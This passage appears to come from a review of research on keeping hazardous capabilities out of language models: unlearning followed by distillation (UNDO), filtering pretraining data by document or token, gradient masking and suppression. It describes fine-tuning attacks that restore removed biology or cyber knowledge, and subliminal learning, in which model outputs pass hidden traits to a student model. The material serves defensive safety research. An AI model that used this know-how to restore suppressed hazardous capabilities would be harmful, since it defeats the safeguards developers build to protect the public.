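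Lee and colleagues conclude that distillation can depend on how well the teacher loses one skill while keeping the other. Because the RMU teacher did worse at both, we can't tell from the comparison which shortcoming mattered. Its remaining ability to multiply seems the likelier cause, and 6.8 per cent may understate that ability. Suppose a teacher asked for 7 × 8 gives 56 a probability of 5 per cent and 54 a probability of 6 per cent. It gets the question wrong, but a student trained on the full probabilities learns that 56 is a far better answer than most.

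Leaks of this kind have made the method fail at least once. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on simple stories to unlearn telling those that involved trees, then distilled it into a small student. An attacker could easily restore the student's ability to tell such stories. They say filtering the data would have prevented this.

A related preliminary test skipped the unlearning and instead removed the forget text from the distillation corpus. The student still did well on the forget text, because the teacher's predictions on the remaining stories revealed enough about it. The paper gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of which the model should forget. The developer can delete every sentence about that place and keep a harmless sentence about the other, but just before the harmless sentence names its place, the teacher will give a high probability to both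 places.

The same shortcut worked for Korean, which appears in very different contexts from English. Hazardous and ordinary virology appear in much more similar contexts, so the stories about trees may be a better guide to what a developer would face.

### UNDO, the cheaper variant

Training a student from random weights took as many steps as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues devised Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

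*θ*(student) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(teacher) + *α* *β* *N*.

Here *N* is noise, a set of random weights of the kind used to start a new network. The mixing coefficient *α* sets how much of the teacher to replace, and *β* sets the size of the noise. The student is an exact copy of the teacher when *α* is 0 and a fresh network when *α* and *β* are both 1.

Their main experiments used a *β* of 0.1. Take an *α* of 0.6, a teacher weight of 0.050 and a random draw of 0.030. The student's weight is then

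0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.030 = 0.0218.

If the random weights are about as large as the teacher's on average, the student's weights as a whole have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the teacher's. So at this setting, UNDO damages the network mainly by shrinking its weights, and the noise adds little. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can also be effective.

Distillation then repairs the student until it regains 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

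They measured robustness by where the student falls between the unlearned model and the oracle after the same attack:

robustness = (*P*(UNDO) − *P*(unlearned)) / (*P*(oracle) − *P*(unlearned)),

where *P* is performance on the forget set. As an invented example, suppose the attack brings the unlearned model to 80 per cent on multiplication, the oracle to 50 and the UNDO student to 65. The robustness is then −15/−30, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that the student did as well as the oracle against that attack.

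Across eleven values of *α* from 0.1 to 0.8, robustness and compute rose together, and the relationship was roughly linear for Korean. An *α* of 0.2 was enough to noticeably slow the relearning of Korean, but arithmetic required at least 0.55. At 0.6, the student needed about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus to recover its English, and about 20 per cent in the arithmetic set-up. The size of the noise mattered much less than *α*.

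With *α* at 0.6, UNDO was also more robust than GradDiff, MaxEnt, SAM and RepNoise after attacks of 40 and 500 steps. At its strongest setting, it matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining needs and labels for 0.01 per cent of the data.

The compute figure counts only the student's training steps. Each step also requires the teacher's probabilities, and running a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the compute per step. By this rough calculation, the total is 80 to 107 per cent of the compute needed for retraining, so UNDO saves much more labelling than computation. The total also excludes the compute already used for the original pretraining.

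One unlearning researcher who commented on the work had hoped for nearly complete robustness with 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Reaching half the oracle's robustness took around 30 per cent, which the researcher called "brutally expensive". Lee and colleagues replied that the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between noise levels, and that large developers may have faster ways to distil.

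The researchers were also surprised that full distillation took as long as pretraining. The commenter would have expected about a tenth of the time. The small original models may have been trained too briefly, which made pretraining seem to need little compute. If distillation takes relatively less compute for large models, UNDO would too.

### The test on Gemma

Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion weights, was the only model tested that people use. Lee and colleagues made it unlearn WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with an *α* of 0.25 and no added noise. They tried seven kinds of relearning attack, varying the data, format and text length. Some attacks also shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning.

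UNDO slowed relearning in every combination of subject and unlearning method, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88 points. SAM and RepNoise offered a similar balance between general ability and resistance to relearning, so UNDO did not have the clear advantage it had shown in the Korean and arithmetic experiments.

Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little. Google had pretrained Gemma on 2 trillion tokens, while they distilled on 300 million, or 0.015 per cent as many. They also lacked Google's corpus, so they used educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations. With so little text, the student could not recover from heavier damage:

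| *α* | MMLU after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

The setting that worked well in the small experiments left Gemma no better than guessing. If Gemma also needed 35 per cent of its pretraining corpus to recover at that setting, it would need 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as the Gemma experiment used.

Their explanation is plausible, but the Gemma experiment can't confirm it, because some of the slower relearning may also come from the damage that lowered the MMLU score. There was also no oracle version of Gemma to compare with, so the result shows that UNDO improved on its teachers but not how close it came to removal.

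Preparing the labelled sample was harder than its small size suggests, because the forget and retain texts that come with WMDP differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are. A model can tell them apart by an incidental feature, do well on the unlearning loss and still answer the test questions. Lee and colleagues addressed this by having another language model rewrite both sets as questions and answers. Labelling 0.01 per cent of the data takes a developer little work only if that sample isolates the capability.

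Lee and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a test on a larger model.

### Whether outputs can carry a hidden capability

Research on subliminal learning has shown that a model's outputs can pass on traits that aren't apparent in them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened when the two models shared a base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

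A preference for owls is much simpler than a dangerous capability, so Dubiński and colleagues tried to transmit a skill. They taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no training text could have described. This teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. They removed all digits and task-related words, and trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position.

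The student's predictions accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. Before this training, the base model rarely answered in the right format. A student trained only on the words the teacher had chosen, without the probabilities, learned the format but could not predict the outputs.

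Unlearn-and-Distill also trains the student on probabilities over ordinary text, so a skill might leak in the same way. This possibility makes it hard to confirm that the outputs carry no trace of the skill, but it doesn't refute the argument that knowledge must appear in the outputs to reach the student. The Qwen teacher, however, could perform its skill openly, and a teacher that suppresses a skill might transmit less of it.

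Shared starting weights help to explain the transfer. Suppose that the teacher and the student both start from weights *θ*₀ and training has moved the teacher by a small amount *Δ*. Their outputs now differ by about *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the outputs. If the student takes a step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by *η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

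*Δ* · (*η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*) = *η* ‖*JΔ*‖²,

which is never negative. If the teacher's change affects these outputs at all, imitating them moves the student partly in the direction the teacher took. Some of that movement may affect behaviour on quite different text. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the original theorem as a local guarantee of this sort, covering the first step near a shared start. Over many steps, the student may find other ways to match the outputs.

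This guarantee does not extend to a student with unrelated random weights, because the same weight has a different role in each network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two networks must share the internal structures that link a bias to a shift in outputs. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by a contributor to the distillation paper, cites subliminal learning as a reason to expect distillation into fresh weights to work.

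More recent evidence weakens that reassurance. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. A run passed if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of runs passed, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19 per cent passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The largest rise in this second group was 61.1 points, so different starting weights usually make transfer very weak but don't rule out a large effect.

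Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only small added matrices, and reports that it disappears when all the weights are trained. If that holds generally, it would remove the worry about distillation into fresh weights, which trains all of them. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model after training all its weights.

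The students in these experiments were already pretrained and had learned what the animals were. A randomly initialised student starts with no knowledge but trains on the teacher's outputs for far longer, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how much would leak to it. Lee and colleagues' relearning curves are more direct evidence. Their best students relearned about as slowly as the oracle, so little useful Korean or multiplication can have passed through the outputs in those cases.

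UNDO is more exposed because its student starts with a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights, including any that hold the suppressed capability, so hidden knowledge can reach the student without passing through the outputs. Distillation may then help repair that knowledge. The gap between the teacher's weights and the student's starting weights is *α*(*θ*(teacher) − *βN*), and the reasoning above suggests that imitation would at first move the student's weights back toward the teacher's. Parts of the network that served both languages could recover along with the English, but parts that served only Korean would get no help, because the MaxEnt teacher's outputs no longer depend on them.

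This is a conjecture, since the guarantee covers only small gaps and an *α* of 0.6 produces a large one. It fits the finding that less damaged students relearned faster. A direct test would be to distil the same teacher into two equally damaged students, one a copy of the teacher and the other a copy of an oracle. If the teacher's copy relearned faster, the leftover weights would be responsible.

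### Removal or retraining

Unlearn-and-Distill applies post-hoc training only to the teacher, which the developer doesn't release. The released weights come from a new training run, which in these experiments was as long as pretraining. The method is therefore retraining, with the teacher's outputs replacing a filtered corpus, and its success doesn't show that post-hoc training can remove a capability. UNDO shifts from post-hoc training towards retraining as *α* rises, and it becomes robust only as the student needs more retraining.

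*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* goes further, suggesting that robust post-hoc unlearning may be impossible, at least without a lot of compute. On this view, a network stores a capability in weights that also support many others, so removing it means rebuilding much of the network. The essay holds that robust removal requires enough damage to the network, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it. The noise experiments support this view for the methods tested, but they can't rule out a method that needs less compute. Xiao and colleagues' method, which kept biology scores close to chance after an attack, leaves that possibility open.

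The commenter who objected to the amount of compute UNDO needs also questioned whether unlearning the teacher has any advantage over filtering the data. The commenter argued that an RMU model produces something like noise only on text it recognises as harmful, so distilling it would amount to using the teacher as a filter. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same small labelled sample, using little compute. Lee and colleagues replied that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text may matter too, as in the data-centre example. The commenter was only about 60 per cent sure that the objection held for RMU, and neither side had run the experiment that would settle it.

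Lee and colleagues also see an advantage in timing. A developer can observe what the first model does, adjust the unlearning until the behaviour disappears, and only then distil it. With data filtering, the developer sees the effects only after training the model. The commenter doubted that a behavioural test of shallow unlearning would reveal much, but agreed that a run of UNDO using little compute could serve as a trial before a full distillation, which takes far more.

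Unlearning the teacher first adds little cost for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because that developer has to train the new weights anyway. But a developer who wants to release a model as large as the original would have to pay for something close to a second pretraining run.

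## Keeping the capability out during pretraining

A developer can avoid a second training run by removing the unwanted material from the corpus before the first. If the filter caught everything, the released model would be an oracle, meaning a model that never trained on that material. Real filters miss some of the material and remove text the developer wanted to keep. The developer also has to decide what to filter before seeing what the model can do.

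### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a web corpus and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's biology questions but match an unfiltered model on everything else.

Their filter starts with a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model picked from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A quick automated search of the whole corpus cleared the 91.58 per cent of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A classifier could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the corpus. The classifier was a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples of hazardous biology, general biology and other text. Filtering took about a day and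 a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training a model.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the list flags, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructive and specialised text. The strong filter deleted 9.36 per cent of the documents in that last part, while a weaker version that used the classifier there deleted 4.96 per cent. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

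For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, the post-hoc method labelled RR in the Llama comparison, to the unfiltered model. In a second version, they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to draw out the unwanted answers and trains the model to withhold them anyway.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on WMDP's biology forget set, the documents that had supplied the list of terms. The attack made two passes over the set, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. They ran it four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice training only small added matrices. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with post-hoc defences.

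The filtered models resisted fine-tuning, but they still learned from it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that up to 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost performance. Those steps use 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of what the model saw in pretraining. But a filtered model is the closest thing at this size to one that never learned the material, so the fine-tuning needed to restore its performance also roughly measures how much training it takes to teach the knowledge. Restoring the capability after circuit breaking takes less than a tenth as much training, so circuit breaking suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it.

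O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the attack with ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is better evidence that the knowledge is absent than the number of steps is, because harmless text can bring back knowledge a model has kept, as it did with Siddiqui and colleagues' airplanes, but can't teach it about viruses it has never read about. Rosati and colleagues dispute that such absence guarantees slow relearning, but their objection does not affect this result.

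### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions just by always choosing the longest answer, so they used two smaller sets. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 fill-in questions, which never show the model the options side by side. Instead, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and corrects for length.

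Which defence is better depends on the test. On the fill-in questions, the filtered models scored at chance, and filtering was a slightly better defence than circuit breaking. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-breaking models. The difference between the tests grew when O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the models' activations in a way tuned to produce right answers on 32 other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprisingly large amount but had little effect on their fill-in scores.

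The researchers suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. This is supported by one of their failed experiments, in which they had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and trained filtered models on the result. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. The models couldn't have learned true answers from false biology, so they had probably learned enough of the vocabulary to rule out some options.

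The fill-in result is therefore more believable, but it concerns a modest amount of knowledge. To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the standard biology questions, not far above the score from always choosing the longest answer. A stronger model would have had more knowledge for filtering to remove, and it might also work out more from the data the filter left in.

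Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question. Models trained with circuit breaking did badly even then, because the method interferes with how they process the subject.

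Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, and models with both did best across most of the attacks. But no model held up when it was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions. The fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstract made up for whatever knowledge the filtered model still lacked.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract can also read it without a model. Their test used single abstracts, so it did not cover the harder case of a model that combines many supplied papers into a plan. For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful, because the provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of hazardous papers only for trusted users.

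Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest this is because a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to help with a virus, but needs no particular facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

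### Filtering single tokens

Whole documents are a coarse unit to filter. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English pages, but the model learned basic French from those that quoted a few words of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this example as a reason to filter tokens instead.

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, aiming to keep out medicine while retaining the neighbouring subject of biology. Only about 23 per cent of the pages contained no medical tokens. A document classifier marked 18 per cent of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Filtering by document would therefore have left medical phrases in the pages it kept and removed as much ordinary text as medical text.

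The simpler form of token filtering, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens out of the loss:

loss = Σ *m*ₜ × (−ln *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)),

where *m*ₜ is 0 if token *x*ₜ is medical and 1 if it is not. The model never practises predicting the medical words, but it still reads them when it predicts the ordinary words that follow, so it may learn something about what they mean. The stricter form, removal, also replaces every medical token with the same placeholder before the model reads the page. In the sentence "She had to insert the catheter before lunch", the model would see "She had to", three placeholders or so, and "before lunch". This hides the medical words completely but leaves gaps in the text.

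Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the internal activity of an existing language model into thousands of separate features. Claude models described each feature and selected the medical ones, about 600 of which passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked. This procedure is too slow for a whole corpus, so they used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on that sample.

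Token filtering gave a better trade-off than document filtering. In models with 521 million weights, it could worsen predictions on medical text as much as document filtering did while doing less harm to predictions on biology.

The largest models scored near chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the loss-masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with removal explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of low temperatures. A model that had learned the answers and was withholding them would be unlikely to make such mistakes.

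### Absence stated in compute

Rathi and Radford also express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Take a filtered model that used an amount of compute *C* in pretraining and reached some loss on medical text. Then find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, and divide:

slowdown = *C* / (compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss).

For models with 1.8 billion weights, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering produced one of about 30-fold. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

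The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown deserves some caution. In this kind of experiment, training text grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size. The model with 1.8 billion weights would have used roughly 900 times as much compute as one with 61 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore compares it with an unfiltered model well below the stated range of sizes, where the estimate may depend on extending a trend. Loss on medical text also favours methods that keep the model from training on exactly those tokens, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, which is why the exam results matter.

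The slowdown measures how much medicine the model failed to learn, not how much training an attack would take, since an attacker starts from a model that already reads English and knows some biology. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss, the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had been through RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. That last figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different post-hoc methods and different measures of success, and medicine is much more common on the web than the biology of weapons, so a document filter probably leaves more of it behind.

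The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids rather than words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 in rank correlation without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

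So filtering works better at larger scale mainly because unfiltered models learn much more. The filtered models also improved with scale on proteins from a group they had never seen, because other proteins follow some of the same rules. Even with the wider gap between filtered and unfiltered models, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing viral proteins restored its predictions. This cost about 80 dollars in processor time and used well under 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain it.

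Results conflict on how model size affects relearning. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn the capability, but in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments they needed a larger share. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of relearning became a smaller fraction, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text.

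### Confining the knowledge to disposable weights

A filter has to recognise unwanted text, and the model trains on whatever it misses. Selective gradient masking is meant to address this. The model trains on the unwanted text, but the training program confines what it learns there to a few weights, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* from gradient routing, a more general technique that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024.

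The developer first reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the larger of the two experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depends on the label:

- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but the correction changes only the reserved weights.
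- On text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- On everything else, including text the classifier is unsure about, training runs as usual and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Most of what mislabelled text teaches ends up in the reserved weights, even though the third rule lets that text update the whole network. Once the reserved weights begin to handle the unwanted subject, they contribute much of the prediction for an unlabelled page about it, so they receive most of the correction. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed the two groups of weights.

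They also measured how much the model still learned from unwanted text that had not been labelled. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Less than 1 per cent of the missed text therefore had any lasting effect, whereas all of it would have with a filter. This share also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, Spanish, like Korean, is easy to separate from English, so this is a favourable case.

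Removing biology from Wikipedia was a harder case. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights and compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To test how well each model resisted relearning, they fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained without filtering.

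| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

Relearning therefore took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU. The attacker had to supply about two thirds as much biology text as the original corpus, which contained about 137 million tokens of it. This is much closer to teaching the subject from the beginning than to recovering knowledge the model still had.

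But selective gradient masking was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Its advantage is that it keeps more neighbouring knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured each loss by how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was 67 per cent for the strict filter, 38 per cent for gradient masking and 7 per cent for the weak filter. On general knowledge, gradient masking lost about 5 per cent by the same measure, while both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because they used the freed training time for additional general articles.

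A single training run can also produce two models, one with the reserved weights for trusted users and one without them. The settings that best removed biology from the second model also left the first model poor at it. Looser settings improved the first model's biology but slightly weakened the removal.

These models are very small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that the largest model previously used with gradient routing had 5 billion weights, and describes new experiments on models with 8 and 32 billion. The new experiments add trainable parts to finished models and keep the original weights fixed, so they are not evidence about keeping knowledge out during pretraining.

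### Suppressing the subject while the model learns

A developer can also use the unwanted text to make the model worse at the subject throughout pretraining, instead of hiding the text or confining its effects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first removed the most medical pages from a corpus, up to a fifth of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages, which made the model worse at predicting them.

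They then counted how many millions of tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss on such papers:

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
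| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression hardly changed the loss on general text, but it hurt performance on biology somewhat more than filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and heavier token filtering for that model than for the smaller ones, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable.

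If the filtered model is a rough stand-in for one that never learned the capability, restoring the capability after suppression takes about 20 times as much effort as teaching it to a model that lacks it. Suppression therefore adds tamper resistance beyond what absence alone provides. That extra resistance may be less durable against attackers who look for a way around it. On medical questions, the suppressed and token-filtered models performed about equally well by the end of a longer attack.

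The first column is more troubling for filtering. It suggests that a model with a billion weights can make up for the missing medical pages with 100,000 tokens, a few dozen papers at most, while Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of biology. The difference probably comes from the model that the filtered one has to match. Glarou and Jaggi use an unfiltered model trained on web pages but not fine-tuned on medical papers. A filtered model can catch up with it partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on articles of the same kind, so learning the style gave the attacker no such advantage. Rathi and Radford used the same target as Glarou and Jaggi, so the figures from both are better for judging which method is stronger than for estimating how much training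 it would take to restore the subject.

### What filtering costs

Scanning the corpus takes little compute, so the main drawback of filtering is its mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in testing, but that only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. A developer who wants to catch nearly everything has to accept losing harmless documents, since a stricter definition of "hazardous" would let more hazardous ones through.

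Filtering is less effective if it misses even a small share of the documents. In the Spanish experiment, the filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few per cent of the Spanish stories got past the filter. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels and found that the first few errors did the most harm. They could make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove far more text and then training a larger model, which learned the wanted subjects from what remained. This works only for a developer with spare compute, and the heaviest filters made the models worse at everything.

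Token classifiers coped with poor labels better than document classifiers did. Rathi and Radford trained some on labels for whole documents and some on the output of a much weaker classifier. The token classifiers did better than the weak labels they were trained on, while document classifiers did worse than theirs. This is useful for filtering text about weapons research, where experts who can label it are scarce. But the experiments filtered medical text, which has a large, familiar vocabulary. It may be harder for a classifier to spot a sentence that is dangerous only in the hands of someone who already knows the rest of a procedure.

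Filtering can weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects even when the data is labelled correctly, because subjects overlap. Removing only the biology articles from Wikipedia made the model slightly worse at medicine and chemistry, and token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores in Rathi and Radford's experiments. A developer filtering out virology would expect some loss in vaccine research, where many people would want a model's help.

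Filtering also does nothing for a model that already exists. Its developer would have to pretrain again or distil an unlearned version into fresh weights. Distillation needs far fewer labels but not much less computation. Filtering is also much less effective when it starts partway through training. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40 per cent of the way through, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than if they had filtered from the start. Filtering later open-weight models can only limit what they add to the capabilities of models people have already downloaded.

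Filtering may also make models perform worse as training runs grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, models did best on unfiltered web text. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions. One kept only English, and the most severe kept 2.1 per cent of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did better on the whole sample if they were trained on it enough times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might become the better choice at about 10³⁰ operations, some 40 million times the compute used to train one of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

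These were quality filters, which are meant to make a model better by discarding repetitive or badly written pages. Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted clean, educational text. They did not remove a dangerous subject or test whether a model had learned one, so their result doesn't show that a large enough model will learn such a subject despite a safety filter. It does suggest that deleting text hurts a model more once developers have more compute than data, although a safety filter that removes 8 per cent of documents discards much less than filters that remove half or more.

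In another experiment, they added pages whose words they had shuffled into random order, and the larger models still learned something useful from them. Larger models may therefore also learn more from the fragments of a dangerous subject that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that filtering might work better as models grow, but only until the models can learn the subject from a handful of missed examples. Their own models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, showed no sign of reaching that point, but the largest commercial models are far larger.

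## Why a model that never learned a capability can still learn it quickly

Filtering can bring a model close to an oracle, yet fine-tuning can still teach the filtered model what it missed. Rosati and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a lack of knowledge does not guarantee slow learning, because a model with no information about a task can sometimes learn it in a single training step.

### One weight and one step

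The argument uses mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no clue to another. After perfect filtering, the weights have zero mutual information with the excluded data, so studying the weights would not help anyone guess what those data contained. After perfect unlearning, the signals that the model computes from an input have zero mutual information with the right answer.

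Suppose the input *x* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer *y* is *x*. The model has one weight, *a*, and outputs *ax*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 for both inputs, and the mutual information between its output and *y* is zero.

An attacker now fine-tunes the model with the loss ½(*ax* − *y*)². Since *y* equals *x* and *x*² is always 1, the loss for every example is

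½(*a* − 1)².

It starts at ½, and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 changes the weight to

*a* = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1.

The output is now *x*, which is always right, and the loss is zero.

The model learns this quickly because the input already contains the answer and a weight, *a*, already connects the input to the output. The attacker only has to move *a* away from 0. To show that filtering can produce such a model, Rosati and colleagues add a second weight for a harmless task. The developer trains only on harmless data, which changes the second weight and leaves *a* at 0. The finished weights are then independent of the harmful data, but the attack still takes one step.

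No guarantee based on information alone can set a minimum above one update, at least against attackers who can use this kind of training. For example, a guarantee that any model with zero information would take at least 500 updates to teach would be false for this model.

Two models can have the same outputs and the same lack of information, yet differ in whether gradient descent can teach them the capability. Consider a variant with two weights whose output is *abx*. The model outputs 0 if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and also if both weights are 0. In the first case, one update again produces the right answers. In the second, the slope is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never moves them, and the model never learns unless the attacker changes a weight by some other means.

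Information can also remain in a model without making recovery faster. Suppose the earlier one-weight model, whose weight is also its output, is trained on a single harmful example whose answer *y* is 1 or −1. All the other examples are harmless and move the weight towards 0. With a step size of 0.5, a harmful example at the very end of training leaves the weight at 0.5*y*. If ten harmless examples follow it, the weight shrinks to about 0.0005*y*. The weight still has the same sign as *y*, so no information about *y* has been lost. With an attack step size of 0.1 and a target loss of 0.005, recovery takes 16 updates in the first case. In the second it takes 22, which is no faster than for a model that never saw the harmful example.

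These step sizes are invented, but Rosati and colleagues saw a similar though uneven trend in a language model with 160 million weights. The model tended to relearn material faster if that material had appeared later in its training.

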